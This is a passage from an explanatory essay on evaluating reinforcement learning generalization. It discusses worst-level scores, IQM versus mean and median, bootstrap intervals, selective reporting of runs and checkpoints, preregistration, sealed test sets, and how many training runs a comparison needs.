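Rutherford and colleagues found some methods nearly tied on hand-designed grid mazes, and on average with one robot in JaxNav. On the worst random levels, their own method, SFL, was clearly ahead, in JaxNav over a wide range of α. With four robots, and in XLand-MiniGrid, SFL won on both the worst-level or random-level tests and the separate evaluation sets.

Monette and colleagues found a similar pattern with a method called NCC, which learns how often to train on each stored level. NCC did better than earlier methods on hand-designed grid mazes, though the learning curves overlapped a lot. On the worst random mazes, the version of NCC that used exact regret did far better than every other method. In XLand-MiniGrid and Craftax, the worst-level results roughly matched the ordinary ones.

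These studies show the CVaR scores only as curves, but Cho and colleagues' tests of a two-legged walker provide a numerical example. The table shows results after 10,000 updates, averaged over five runs. An attempt counts as solved if its return exceeds 230.

| Terrain | Domain randomization: return | ACCEL: return | Domain randomization: solved (%) | ACCEL: solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 112.6 | 281.7 | 35 | 98 |
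| Roughness | -0.7 | 161.7 | 1 | 56 |
| Hardcore (mixed obstacles) | -19.7 | 37.6 | 0 | 15 |
| Stairs | -17.6 | -38.7 | 0 | 3 |
| Pit gap | -34.4 | -65.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stump | -25.0 | -79.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2.5 | 49.7 | 6 | 29 |

ACCEL has a much higher average return than domain randomization. But on each method's own worst three terrains, ACCEL averages -61 and domain randomization -26, so the ranking reverses. Domain randomization solved none of the hard terrain, so its better score here doesn't show that it copes better with such terrain. A fall subtracts 100 points, so an agent that barely moves may get a better return than one that tries to cross an obstacle and falls. Rutherford and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring success instead of return. Papers that report a worst-level score based on return should also report the success rate.

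### Problems with worst-level scores

CVaR averages each agent's score over that agent's worst levels, which can differ between agents. An agent that fails only on narrow passages and one that fails only on long detours can have the same CVaR. An agent with a higher CVaR therefore doesn't necessarily do better on every level where the other agent fails.

To check this, Rutherford and colleagues also compare methods level by level. For each pair of success rates x and y, they count the levels that one method solves x% of the time and the other solves y% of the time, and display the counts as a grid. In these comparisons, the levels that SFL solved more often outnumbered those that the other method solved more often. The success rates are averaged over training runs, however, so the grid doesn't distinguish a level that half of the runs always solve and the other half never solve from one that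 every run solves half the time.

Unsolvable levels are a bigger problem for CVaR than for an average. Suppose that a share u of all levels is impossible and that the selection finds the worst levels perfectly. If u is less than α, then

measured CVaR = (1 − u/α) × success rate on the solvable levels among the worst α%.

If 0.5% of levels are impossible, even a perfect agent can't score above 50% on the worst 1% of levels, though its overall average drops by only half a percentage point. In Procgen, up to 1% of levels may be impossible, so the worst 1% could consist almost entirely of impossible levels, and every agent would score close to zero on them.

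A program can check whether a maze has a path to the goal, but this is harder with several robots. Rutherford and colleagues check each robot's path separately, so a map can pass even if the robots would block each other. Their robots are half a metre wide and the grid cells are one metre wide, so two robots that meet in a corridor one cell wide have no room to spare.

Procgen has no such check, but Gilewicz and colleagues use a rule that would also work there. They count a level as solvable if any run of any method succeeds on it at least once. They then score the agents on separate episodes, so the success that qualified a level doesn't also raise the score. The rule's weakness is that the set of levels depends on which methods are in the study. It drops levels that are possible but too hard for all of them, and adding a stronger method can bring in harder levels and lower the other methods'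 scores.

The generator's settings also determine what counts as the worst 1%. When Rutherford and colleagues limited mazes to 30 walls instead of 60, the methods nearly tied, even on each method's worst levels. But in JaxNav, SFL kept its lead when they halved the maximum share of the map filled with walls, perhaps because steering a robot around even a few obstacles is difficult.

A generator may not produce each kind of level as often as it occurs in real use. Suppose an agent solves 90% of open levels and 20% of levels with narrow passages. If 5% of generated levels have narrow passages, it averages 86.5%. In a building where half of the routes have them, it would average 55%. Averaging over only the worst 1% of levels (CVaR) doesn't correct for this, because a kind of level that makes up 0.01% of the sample has almost no effect on that average. If researchers publish the success rate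 for each kind of level, users can apply their own weights.

### How training levels affect the test result

A method that chooses its own training levels can prepare an agent for levels unlike the ones it will be tested on. Garcin and colleagues demonstrated this with grid levels in which green "moss" tiles tend to be near the goal and orange "lava" tiles far from it. The agent sees only its immediate surroundings, so it should learn to follow the moss. They generated 512 training levels with this pattern and tested the agents on 200 new ones.

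Some methods trained only on the 512 levels, while domain randomization, ACCEL and a version of PLR also generated their own. The generated levels didn't have to follow the pattern, and in some, moss could lead away from the goal. Agents trained on such levels did well on levels like those they had trained on but poorly on the 200 test levels. Their generalization gap was small because they did poorly on the original 512 levels too.

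Garcin and colleagues therefore define a second measure, the over-generalization gap:

Σ P(ℓ) × R(π, ℓ) − average return on the original training levels,

where P(ℓ) is the probability that the method picks level ℓ for training and R(π, ℓ) is the agent's return on it. A large value means that the agent does much better on the levels its training method chose than on the levels it was supposed to learn.

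Their own method, SSED, generates new levels with a network that imitates the original 512. Its returns on the test levels were 1.25 times those of the next best method. On levels nine times as large, it solved more than twice as many levels as PLR, the next best. Replacing the imitating network with ACCEL's random edits made the results worse, most clearly on the test levels closest to the original ones. This supports their explanation, although the solve rates come from only three training runs.

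The same effect could explain some of the rankings above. Domain randomization trains on nearly the same distribution that a random test set comes from, which should raise its average score on that set. ACCEL's edits tend to add walls, which may prepare agents for labyrinths better than for corridors. In the walker experiment, Cho and colleagues classed none of ACCEL's stored levels as challenging after 10,000 updates, compared with 14.6% of those stored by their own method, TRACED. On the stump terrain, ACCEL solved 0% of attempts and TRACED solved 18%. The methods also differ in other ways, but describing the levels each one trained on makes differences in their results easier to interpret.

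### Test sets in recent papers

Fixed test mazes are still common in papers on environment design. *PACE* (2026) uses 12 hand-designed mazes and a very large generated one, on which its method has a 72.3% solve rate. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026) tests on small, medium and large mazes, four rooms and a corridor. In Lunar Lander, its method beats ACCEL in some test environments and loses in others, but the main results combine these environments into one score.

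Some newer work also uses worst-level tests. Monette and colleagues report worst-level results alongside results on hand-designed mazes. Cho and colleagues use the tests for four robots in JaxNav, where TRACED and SFL performed about equally, with three runs each. Gilewicz and colleagues test on random terrain, shifted terrain and the worst 25% of levels.

Hand-designed levels can also be so hard that they fail to separate methods. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) reports solve rates for four methods on many hand-designed problems, and all four score exactly zero on several of them. These problems lower every method's average without changing the ranking. On one of the more informative problems, the solve rates range from 6% to 62%, but the 95% interval for a method that scored 20% runs from 0% to 80%.

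## How the choice of metric, checkpoint and run changes the result

A study that trains ten agents on each of 16 games and tests each agent ten times during training produces 1,600 scores, but its abstract has room for only one or two numbers. Selective reporting means choosing those numbers after seeing the results, because they look good, without telling readers about the alternatives. A researcher can select the metric (the formula that turns many scores into one), the checkpoint (a copy of the network saved at some point in training) or the run, and the result can mislead readers even if every score is correct.

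If researchers choose a metric before the experiment, the results can't influence the choice, though the metric may still be a poor one. Searching the results for anything interesting is also legitimate if researchers disclose that they did it. The findings of such exploratory analysis are ideas to test in a new experiment, and readers can judge how far to trust them if they know how many things the researchers tried.

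### Three averages and three winners

Suppose three methods each have one training run on each of eight games, with scores normalized between floor and ceiling.

| Method | Scores in games 1 to 8 | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

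A has the highest mean because of its two perfect scores. The median is the middle score, or the average of the two middle scores when the number of scores is even. B has the highest median, and still would if its three worst scores were far below zero. The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. C's four remaining scores are all 0.5, which gives it the highest IQM.

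With several runs per game, researchers usually take the median of the games' average scores, whereas the IQM pools the scores of all runs in all games before dropping any. Agarwal and colleagues, who recommended the IQM to reinforcement learning researchers in 2021, also recommend three other ways of summarizing results:

- The optimality gap is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target γ, where scores above the target count as a shortfall of zero. With γ = 1, the gaps are 0.50 for A, 0.61 for B and 0.54 for C, so A is best. With γ = 0.5, they are 0.13, 0.18 and 0.06, and C is best.
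- The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of one method beats a run of another on a randomly chosen game, with ties counting as half. C has a 62.5% probability of improvement over A, and B has exactly 50% over C.
- A performance profile is a curve that shows what share of runs score above each threshold τ. All runs of A and C score above 0.15, compared with 62.5% of B's. Above 0.55, the shares are 25% for A and C and 62.5% for B.

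If one method's profile is higher at every threshold, its mean, median and IQM are also higher. Here the profiles cross, so a researcher can make any of the three methods the winner by choosing the metric after seeing the results. On Procgen, normalized scores stay below 1, so the optimality gap with γ = 1 equals 1 minus the mean and adds no information.

### Bootstrap intervals

Each of these numbers would change if the researcher trained the agents again. A stratified bootstrap interval estimates by how much, using only the existing runs. For each game with N runs, a program draws N scores at random with replacement, so a score can appear more than once or not at all. It calculates the metric from the scores drawn for all games, then repeats the procedure thousands of times. The 95% interval spans the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results. "Stratified" means that the program draws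 separately within each game, so every game keeps its share of the scores.

The interval is too narrow when there are very few runs, as Agarwal and colleagues found with three runs per game. For the mean, the variance of the redrawn means is on average only (N − 1)/N of what it should be, where N is the number of runs. With three runs, that is two-thirds, so the interval is about 18% too narrow, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 89% of the time. With ten runs, the interval is about 5% too narrow.

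Redrawing only the runs also leaves out other sources of chance. Agarwal and colleagues got much wider intervals on Atari when they redrew the games as well as the runs. For agents that operate computer programs, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes redrawing the test scenarios as well as the repeated attempts at each. In its simulation, redrawing only the attempts made the intervals too narrow. Likewise, if a claim is about new generated levels, the levels need to be redrawn too.

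### The Atari 100k study

Agarwal and colleagues' study is still the most thorough demonstration of these problems, although newer algorithms have since outperformed the ones they studied. They examined Atari 100k, a benchmark that limits an agent to 100,000 training steps, or two to three hours of play, on each of 26 games. Most published results came from three or five runs, and researchers usually compared the median human-normalized score.

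Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times on each game. Each run's score was its average return over 100 episodes after training. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100 to see what a lab with only a few runs might have reported. These runs and some additional ones took between 2,400 and 3,600 GPU-days.

The medians varied so much that published rankings could easily be wrong. For example, OTR's published median was higher than DER's, but DER may be the better algorithm. Even with 50 runs, the medians were still quite uncertain. When SPR was compared with a copy of itself whose scores had been raised by 25%, reliably detecting the difference in medians took 25 runs. Detecting a 10% increase took 100 runs. With no increase, the medians of two sets of 100 runs could still differ by 20%.

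The median of a few runs is also biased, because the median of noisy averages does not, on average, equal the median of the true averages. SPR's expected median differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100, which is more than a third of its 0.08 lead over a version of DrQ. The IQM had much narrower intervals and much less bias than the median. Between three runs and 100, SPR's expected IQM changed by 0.006, while its expected median changed by 0.05.

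The largest errors came from reporting maximum scores. CURL's published result was the best of ten evaluations during training, while DER's was its score at the end of training. That comparison put CURL ahead, but when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, DER far outscored CURL's published result.

SUNRISE, another algorithm, was run with eight settings on each game, and its published score used the best setting for each game. To imitate this, Agarwal and colleagues gave DER a dummy setting that had no effect on the program. Picking the best of eight identical versions for each game reproduced much of SUNRISE's lead over DER. SUNRISE's published lead was therefore weak evidence for its ideas, though they may still be useful.

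### How likely improvements on Procgen were

In their reanalysis of six methods on Procgen, Agarwal and colleagues also calculated the probability of improvement for pairs in which one method had supposedly beaten the other. UCB-DrAC, which alters the images an agent sees in training, had only a 40% to 50% probability of improvement over PLR. Several other supposed improvements had probabilities between 50% and 70%.

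A 60% probability of improvement means that a run of one method beats a run of the other 60% of the time. With enough runs, we can be much more than 60% sure that the first method is better on average. If scores in each game are normally distributed, a 60% probability of improvement corresponds to a lead of about 0.36 standard deviations. With ten runs of each method on 16 games, the standard error of the average lead is √(2/160), or about 0.11 standard deviations. The lead would be more than three times its standard error, and therefore very unlikely to be due to luck.

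A probability of 60% can describe a real but modest improvement. UCB-DrAC's probability of 40% to 50% gives no sign that it improves on PLR. The measure also doesn't account for the size of a win, so a method that wins narrowly in most games and loses badly in the rest can have a probability above 50% but a lower mean score than the method it is compared with.

### What the IQM leaves out

The IQM is still a standard metric. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends it along with performance profiles. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) uses it with the optimality gap, and finds that the apparent best algorithm also depends on the training data and on how much each algorithm is tuned. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) explains that the IQM is usually used on Atari 100k because agents' very high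 scores in a few easy games, such as Breakout and Boxing, inflate the mean. Its method has an IQM 34% higher than one rival's and does better than that rival in 19 of the 26 games.

But a low score isn't necessarily an accident of training. Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025) object in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the interquartile mean "eliminates entire tasks rather than statistical anomalies". They list four agents' average scores on the 26 games of Atari 100k, where 1 is human level. In the six worst games, the averages are between 0.014 and 0.093, so the agents barely beat random play.

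The table shows what happens to four metrics calculated from these 26 averages if the scores in the six worst games double. Lim and colleagues propose the last metric.

| Metric | Original scores | Six worst scores doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Median | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IQM | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Harmonic mean of two halves | 0.34 | 0.39 |

The IQM and the median don't change, and the mean hardly changes because a few huge scores dominate it. A researcher trying to raise any of the three would have little reason to work on the hardest games.

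To compute the harmonic mean, Lim and colleagues split the games into 13 where agents did well compared with humans and 13 where they did badly. If the average scores on the two halves are a and b, the metric is 2ab / (a + b), which is high only if both are high. DIAMOND, the agent with the highest overall mean at the time, scored 21 times as high on the easier half as on the harder half, where it was the worst of the agents compared.

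Each half of the new metric is still an ordinary mean, so one easy game can dominate its half. The formula also fails for negative scores, which occur on Procgen whenever an agent scores below the floor. If the two halves average −0.1 and 0.5, for example, their harmonic mean is −0.25, which is lower than either. Lim and colleagues also introduce the metric together with their own agent, JEDI, which ranks first on it but second on the mean, the IQM and the optimality gap over all 26 games. They report all of these results, but a metric is more convincing if it was in use before the method that ranks first on it.

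The IQM can also hide failed runs. *SUN* (2026), a paper on how agents explore, compares several versions of its method by how much of each environment they cover. One version ranks second by the IQM but only fifth by the median. It collapsed in some runs on the two hardest mazes, and the IQM dropped those runs, while the median uses each maze's average, which includes them. The paper prefers the IQM for this reason, since it describes typical performance. A user who can train only once might reasonably conclude the opposite, because that run could be one that collapses.

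Dropping the worst scores is especially risky in tests of generalization. On Procgen, with ten runs on each of 16 games, the IQM drops the lowest 40 of 160 scores. An agent that fails completely on new levels in four games could therefore have the same IQM as one that does moderately well in them, as long as those four are the worst games for both. Those could be the games where the agent memorized its training levels. The IQM also drops each method's worst scores separately, so it may compare two methods on different sets of games.

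In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took agents already trained on Atari games, mostly from public repositories, and tested them on about 30 variations of the games. Most of the variations were meant to be easier, such as a road-crossing game in which the cars stand still. All the agents did worse on the variations, but the interquartile mean (IQM) of one agent, IMPALA, stayed above expert human level. Because the IQM leaves out the lowest quarter of scores, an agent could reach this level while failing completely on a quarter of the variations. The appendix gives results for each variation, so readers can check whether IMPALA did.

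The main argument for the interquartile mean (IQM) is weaker on Procgen than on Atari. Mohanty and colleagues chose the mean for the Procgen competition because normalized scores there can hardly exceed 1, so a few games are unlikely to dominate it. Agarwal and colleagues note that trimming makes an average more precise when scores have extreme values but less precise when they are normally distributed. For Procgen scores between floor and ceiling, the mean seems the better main result to report, with the IQM beside it for comparison with other papers.

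The hardest games need a separate score, whichever average a paper reports first. Agarwal and colleagues suggest the mean of the lowest 25% of run scores, which is 0.20 for method A in the first table, 0 for B and 0.25 for C. A table of all 16 games is even better because it shows which games an agent fails.

### What picking the best run adds

If a researcher trains several agents with the same method and reports only the best, the score will be too high by a predictable amount. For normally distributed scores, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. The small memory-free agents in *Memory or a Clock?* averaged 58.9% with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, which gives these expected scores:

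| Runs trained | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 58.9 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 68.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 71.5 |

If a new method were identical to an old one, comparing the best of five runs of the new method with the old method's average would still show a gain of 9.5 points.

Comparing the best run of each method is still unfair, because it favors the method whose results vary more. Suppose two methods both average 60%, with standard deviations of 4 and 12 points. The best of five runs would score about 65% on average for the first and 74% for the second, so the less reliable method would appear 9 points better.

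The result also depends on whether researchers pick the best run before or after averaging over games. The final of the Procgen competition averaged each trial over 20 games and then took the best of three trials. If scores vary independently between trials with a standard deviation of σ in each game, this raises the result by 0.85σ / √20, or 0.19σ. Picking the best trial separately for each game would raise it by the full 0.85σ, because the average would then include only each game's highest score. SUNRISE's published score involved selection within each game. Choosing the best of eight equally good settings, each averaged over three runs, adds 1.42σ / √3, or 0.82σ, in every game.

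The competition's winner scored 0.608 in the generalization track and the second team scored 0.529, so picking the best trial probably didn't decide first place. The third team was only 0.010 behind the second. If one team's trials had a standard deviation of 0.02 and another's had 0.01, the best-of-three rule would favour the more variable team by about 0.008, which is most of that gap.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that training N agents and keeping the best is a different algorithm from training one, and that a researcher who has done it once has a single run of that algorithm. They are answering one defence of reporting the best run, which is that a user could also train several agents and keep the best. For a fair test, the researcher would have to repeat the whole procedure several times and give the rival method the same number of attempts. The researcher would also have to pick the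 best agent on validation levels and score it on separate test levels, since a user can't choose an agent by its results on levels it hasn't yet encountered.

Testing many hypotheses has a similar effect. If a method makes no difference, a test at the usual 5% threshold still finds a significant effect one time in 20. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With 16, one for each Procgen game, it is 56%. Trying the mean, the median and the IQM on the same runs also raises the chance of a false positive, but by less than three independent tests would, because the three metrics are usually correlated.

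### Picking the best checkpoint

Scores fluctuate during training, so reporting the best checkpoint also raises the result. Some of this fluctuation is evaluation noise. For the memory-free agent in the audit, the noise in a score on 64 maps has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. If a researcher tested ten equally good checkpoints once each on those maps, the highest score would overstate that checkpoint's performance by about 7 points.

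Choosing a checkpoint is harmless if the choice and the final score use different levels. In the second part of the audit, every agent played 32 validation maps during training, and the checkpoint that did best on them then played 64 new maps. With these checkpoints, the LSTM led the large memory-free network that had a clock by 3.3 points. The audit also compared the two using the weights from the end of training and an older set of test maps, where the LSTM led by 4.9 points. Both leads were far below the 15-point threshold set in advance, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the checkpoint.

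When an agent is tested on shifted levels, the validation levels used to choose its checkpoint should come from the training distribution. Choosing the checkpoint that does best on levels where the coin has been moved, for example, uses information about the shift, just as tuning an image classifier on the test distribution does.

### The highest score across five seeds

Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025) present BREEZE in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. The method learns from recorded data without rewards and must then perform tasks it receives only at test time. They write in an appendix that they "selected the highest domain-level score across 5 random seeds". Read literally, this means they trained five agents and reported the best.

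Other parts of the paper suggest a milder form of selection, in which Zheng and colleagues chose the best checkpoint rather than the best run. The main text describes the reported number as "the highest aggregated mean performance across random seeds" during training, and the tables give averages over five seeds with standard deviations. A single best seed would have no standard deviation across seeds. Zheng and colleagues most likely averaged the five learning curves and reported the highest point of the average, but the wording is ambiguous.

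The agents were tested every 10,000 updates over a million updates, which gives about 100 checkpoints. If all the checkpoints were equally good and their scores varied independently, the best score would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Averaging each checkpoint's score over five seeds would reduce this gap to 2.5 / √5, or about 1.1, standard deviations of a single seed's score. The real effect is probably smaller, since early checkpoints are worse and neighbouring ones are similar.

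In the main comparison, Zheng and colleagues appear to have picked the peak score for every method. This may have helped the other methods more than BREEZE, which had smoother learning curves in many of the tests. The comparison on a simulated kitchen is less balanced because it sets BREEZE's highest average over four seeds beside scores that an earlier paper reported for the other methods. If those scores come from the end of training, BREEZE has an advantage.

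The label "IQM" on the main results is also ambiguous. For one set of walking tasks, BREEZE's overall score is 693, which is the plain average of its four task scores: (907 + 938 + 320 + 606) / 4. An IQM over the tasks would drop the highest and lowest scores and give 757. Zheng and colleagues presumably used the IQM at an earlier step, such as combining the repeated tests of each task. They could have removed both doubts by stating which scores went into the IQM and how they chose the checkpoint.

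They do state clearly that they used maxima in a separate experiment on network designs, where they took each run's peak as an estimate of the best a design could achieve. Readers therefore know what the number means and can decide whether a design's best achievable result is useful to know.

### Plans fixed in advance

The most direct remedy for selective reporting is to write down the main metric, number of runs, checkpoint rule and success threshold before any results exist. Preregistration means posting this dated plan on a public register so that others can compare it with the published paper.

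In the audit, Reveron-Fonseca planned three main comparisons and corrected for testing all three, although he never ran the third. The correction raised the p-value for the LSTM's lead over the large network with a clock from 0.021 to 0.041. He also looked at 46 of the 80 main runs before all 80 had finished, and then added another network to the study. Because he labelled the added comparisons exploratory and gave them no verdict, readers can treat them differently from the planned ones.

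A researcher can plan an analysis in advance and still choose an unsuitable metric. For example, one who preregisters the IQM on Procgen could miss that the agent fails in four games. A vague plan also leaves room for choice, for example if it gives the outcome only as "performance on new levels" without naming the levels, the checkpoint or the average. If the plan is private, like the one in the audit, readers have to trust its author, because they can't check whether the author ran a pilot, disliked the result and rewrote the plan.

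Preregistration also shouldn't stop researchers from running experiments they hadn't planned. One such experiment, which gave a clock to the network whose memory was erased, best explained the LSTM's advantage. Its result is valuable evidence, though it would be stronger if repeated with new runs.

### Test sets opened once

A sealed test set consists of levels that nobody uses until the analysis is fixed. For the audit, Reveron-Fonseca generated 64 new maps and removed any that matched the 192 already in the study. He committed to the analysis before opening the set. The software recorded the opening and would not open the set again with a different analysis.

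A sealed test set gives a blind test only the first time it is used. After the main result, Reveron-Fonseca tested two more types of agent on the same maps. Those agents had never seen the maps, but he already knew how the other agents had scored on them, so the test was no longer blind. In the Procgen competition, the organizers built four games that the teams could not access and trained the teams' programs on them. But the organizers had already used these hidden games in earlier rounds, and they evaluated 4,805 submissions in total. If teams saw their scores between submissions, they could have kept changes that happened to help on the hidden games.

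Generated levels have an advantage here over fixed games, because a generator can replace a test set that has already been used with almost no effort. Researchers could even agree to test on level numbers drawn after the agents are finished. This works for held-out levels, but shifted levels require someone to invent the shift, and once it is public, others can train for it. For example, researchers who work on goal misgeneralization already know about moving CoinRun's coin.

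Sealing also can't make up for a test set that is too small, because its levels may happen to be easy.

### Publishing every run

If researchers publish the score of every run in every game, readers can calculate whichever metric they prefer. The Procgen reanalysis was possible only because earlier researchers shared their individual runs. Agarwal and colleagues also published all the runs from their own experiments. The audit adds every checkpoint and the outcome of every test episode, so others can also check the choice of checkpoint.

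This remedy fails if researchers select which runs to publish. A researcher might restart a run that looks unpromising and publish only the second attempt. In the audit, the software logs every run, and a failed run stops the series until someone restarts it by hand with the same seed. This happened twice, and the partial results were kept.

Outsiders can't always check for missing runs by repeating the experiment. On the laptop processor used for the audit, repeating six runs with the same seeds produced identical weights. But when Agarwal and colleagues trained DER twice with the same 100 seeds on GPUs, which don't always carry out calculations in the same order, the two sets of scores were only weakly correlated. When runs can't be reproduced exactly, a repeated run that scores lower than the published one isn't evidence that anyone selected the result.

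## What a report on generalization should contain

Released runs are of limited use unless readers know which levels the agents played, how the researchers tuned each method and where the reference scores came from. Several studies of reproducibility in reinforcement learning have measured how much such details matter and recommend what to report. They used simulated robots and small control tasks instead of generated levels, so their advice covers only part of what a report on generalization needs.

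### One algorithm that looks like two

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten agents to run in HalfCheetah, a simulation of a two-legged body, using the same algorithm and settings but different random seeds. When they split the ten runs at random into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms, and the difference between them had a p-value of 0.0016. They don't fully explain how they calculated this p-value from the curves, so the curves are better evidence than the p-value.

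Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) did something similar in *How Many Random Seeds?*, presenting five runs of another algorithm as "Algo1" and five more runs of it as "Algo2". A standard test found a significant difference (p = 0.031). To see how often this happens, they repeatedly drew two groups from 42 runs of one algorithm. With five runs per group, a bootstrap test found a false difference about 10% of the time, twice the intended 5%. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both methods vary equally, did so slightly more than 5% of the time.

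Results depend on the implementation of an algorithm as well as the seed. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO in HalfCheetah with the same network design and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. A new method with a return of 1,000 would beat two of these implementations and fall far below the third, so "we outperform TRPO" means little unless readers know which one the researchers used. Henderson and colleagues recommend checking that a comparison method reaches its originally published score. They also recommend reporting all settings, implementation details and evaluation methods for both the new method and the comparison methods.

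They also show that a return can be misleading. In Swimmer, the agent can earn about 130 points by curling up and flailing, and its learning curve then looks like that of a successful training run. They therefore recommend showing the agent's behaviour along with its score.

### How many runs are enough

*Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) and *Position* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024) also examine how many runs a comparison needs. Answers in the literature range from ten to 10,000 runs, largely because the studies address different questions.

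| Study | Question | Runs per algorithm in each environment |
|---|---|---|
| Colas and colleagues | Do two algorithms differ in one environment? | 10 in their example, after a pilot of 5 |
| Patterson and colleagues | What is one algorithm's average score? | About 30 in their example |
| Jordan and colleagues, 2024 | When are intervals for eight algorithms reliable? | At least 100 |
| Jordan and colleagues, 2020 | How do several algorithms rank across many environments? | 1,000 to 10,000 |

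Colas and colleagues compared two versions of an algorithm in HalfCheetah. With five runs each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, but the difference wasn't significant. They calculated that a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, would miss a real difference of this size 51% of the time with five runs each and 19% of the time with ten. For the more usual two-sided test, the same method gives about 68% and 31%. With ten runs each, they found a significant difference (p = 0.0037).

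Their example used a pilot of five runs, but they recommend at least 20 because a small pilot often underestimates how much scores vary. In one of their calculations, a researcher whose five-run pilot underestimates this variation plans seven runs when 17 are needed.

Patterson and colleagues show that an experiment with few runs can miss rare failures. When they trained DQN in a small navigation task called PuddleWorld, about 5% of runs failed badly, so ten runs have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of including no failure. In their example, all ten runs did well, so the average was too high and four types of confidence interval missed the true value. About 20 runs were enough for an accurate bootstrap interval, and about 30 for an accurate average.

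In 2020, Jordan and colleagues trained 11 algorithms 10,000 times in each of 15 small environments. Even so, with very cautious confidence intervals, they could not separate the top two algorithms from each other or rank the other nine. Less cautious bootstrap intervals separated more algorithms, but they failed in 11.2% of simulated experiments with ten runs and 8.4% of those with 100, above the 5% target.

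For the 2024 study, Jordan and colleagues ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times in each of 14 environments, treated the results as the truth, and drew small samples from them. Their minimum of 100 runs is stricter than many studies need, because they wanted all the intervals to hold at once. They divided the permitted 5% error by 8 × 14 = 112, which raises the confidence level of each interval to roughly 99.96%, and ten or twenty runs contain almost no information about such extremes. A researcher who compares two methods in one game can use an ordinary 95% interval.

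The number of runs needed depends most on the size of the difference to be detected. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a paper on training language models with reinforcement learning, assumes that scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across runs. Under that assumption, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99.

### Intervals or significance tests

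Colas and colleagues prefer Welch's test and would not use a bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compares more tests by their false positive and false negative rates. Patterson and colleagues use bootstrap intervals by default and switch to t-distribution intervals if the scores look roughly normal. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend intervals.

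As Colas and colleagues explain, a test is significant at the 5% level when the matching 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. The interval also shows how large the difference may be. For example, intervals of 0.1 to 20 points and 9 to 11 points both indicate a significant gain, but the second gives a much more precise estimate. It therefore makes sense to report the interval, and to calculate it by Welch's method when there are fewer than 20 runs.

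The interval should be for the difference between methods. Many figures show a separate interval for each method, and readers check whether they overlap, but overlap is not evidence that two methods perform equally well. If both methods have the same standard error, their 95% intervals overlap until the averages are 3.92 standard errors apart, but the difference is already significant at 2.77.

Someone who plans to train a single agent needs to know how much individual agents vary. A confidence interval for the average doesn't show this, because its width shrinks towards zero as runs are added, however much the agents vary. Patterson and colleagues suggest tolerance intervals for this purpose, which estimate a range containing the performance of, for example, 90% of all the agents an algorithm would produce.

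### More runs or better questions

Jordan and colleagues (2024) estimate that reliable intervals would take at least 20 to 50 times the compute of well-known papers that used one to five runs. They doubt that researchers will use that much, and argue that benchmarks should not be the only evidence for an idea, because even a perfect ranking shows which algorithm did better but not why. They recommend more controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. In their survey of reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference, 91% of the papers with experiments compared performance, while about 35% of papers included experiments of the kind they recommend.

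*Memory or a Clock?*, the XLand-MiniGrid audit, supports their argument. Its 188 runs took about 30 hours on one laptop. Hundreds more runs of the original two networks would have measured the LSTM's lead more precisely, but giving the memory-free network a clock explained most of that lead. A well-designed experiment still needs enough runs. The audit used 10 to 20 pairs for each of these comparisons, and three pairs could easily have given the wrong answer about a 3-point lead.

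Rankings are useful to someone who has a new task, has no time for tuning, and wants to know which algorithm usually works. Jordan and colleagues addressed this question in 2020. They required every algorithm to include a rule for choosing its own settings, such as drawing them at random from a fixed range, because otherwise tuning can take the place of learning. In their extreme example, a researcher who counts all of a policy's weights as settings could "tune" an algorithm to play optimally without any training.

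A ranking also depends on how much each environment counts. Jordan and colleagues set the weights through an imaginary game in which one player picks an algorithm and the other picks the environments and reference algorithms that make it look worst. This prevents an algorithm from ranking first just because the designers included many environments that suit it. But the 2024 study found that such weights make the results less precise. With 100 runs, the average interval was 0.183 wide, compared with 0.150 for equal weights, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1.

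A ranking is rarely enough to support a claim about generalization. For example, more runs on ordinary CoinRun levels would never distinguish an agent that has learned to reach the coin from one that has learned to run right, because the coin is always at the right end of those levels.

### Tuning as part of the result

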